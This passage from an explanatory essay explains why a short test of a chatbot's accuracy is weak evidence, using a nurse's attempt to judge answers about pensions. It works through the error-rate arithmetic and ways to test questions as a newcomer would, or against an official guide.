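A short test is weaker evidence of a chatbot's accuracy than people might think. A chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting ten questions in a row right (0.75^10). To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 10%, using the usual 5% standard, the tester would need about 29 right answers and no wrong ones. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like the ones in the test. If an answer about nursing counts as 0.4 of an answer about pensions, as in the nurse's example, 29 right answers about nursing are equivalent to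 about 12 on pensions. Twelve right answers would still be compatible with an error rate of about 22%.

A bad result is quicker to interpret. Three invented references in ten answers are enough to show that the chatbot invents references, which it could do on any subject.

Testing a chatbot on your own field can mislead in both directions, because experts ask harder questions than beginners but also know which details to include. A tax adviser who tries two obscure rules may conclude that the chatbot is hopeless at tax when it would answer most people's questions well. A doctor who describes a patient's symptoms fully may get an excellent answer, then type a vague question about a leaking boiler and expect the same quality. The test can also mislead because some subjects are harder than others for any source, as "Gell-Mann checks" argues.

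A tester can avoid some of these problems by asking questions as a newcomer would. The nurse could leave out the medical terms and ask what a worried relative might type. He could also include a false detail to see whether the chatbot corrects it, or check whether the linked pages support the answer. These results probably carry over to other subjects better than a score for nursing facts, because they depend more on how the chatbot handles questions and sources than on what it has learned about nursing.

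Still, a test on the unfamiliar subject itself is better evidence, and a non-expert can sometimes run one. The nurse could find an official guide to pensions, ask the chatbot ten questions that the guide answers, and compare. The test will miss errors on points the guide doesn't cover, which may be the ones he wanted to ask about.

Any such result can also stop applying if the company replaces the model or the user moves from simple questions to difficult ones. A chatbot that passes can even become more dangerous, because a good record can make users more likely to believe its next error, as happened in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.
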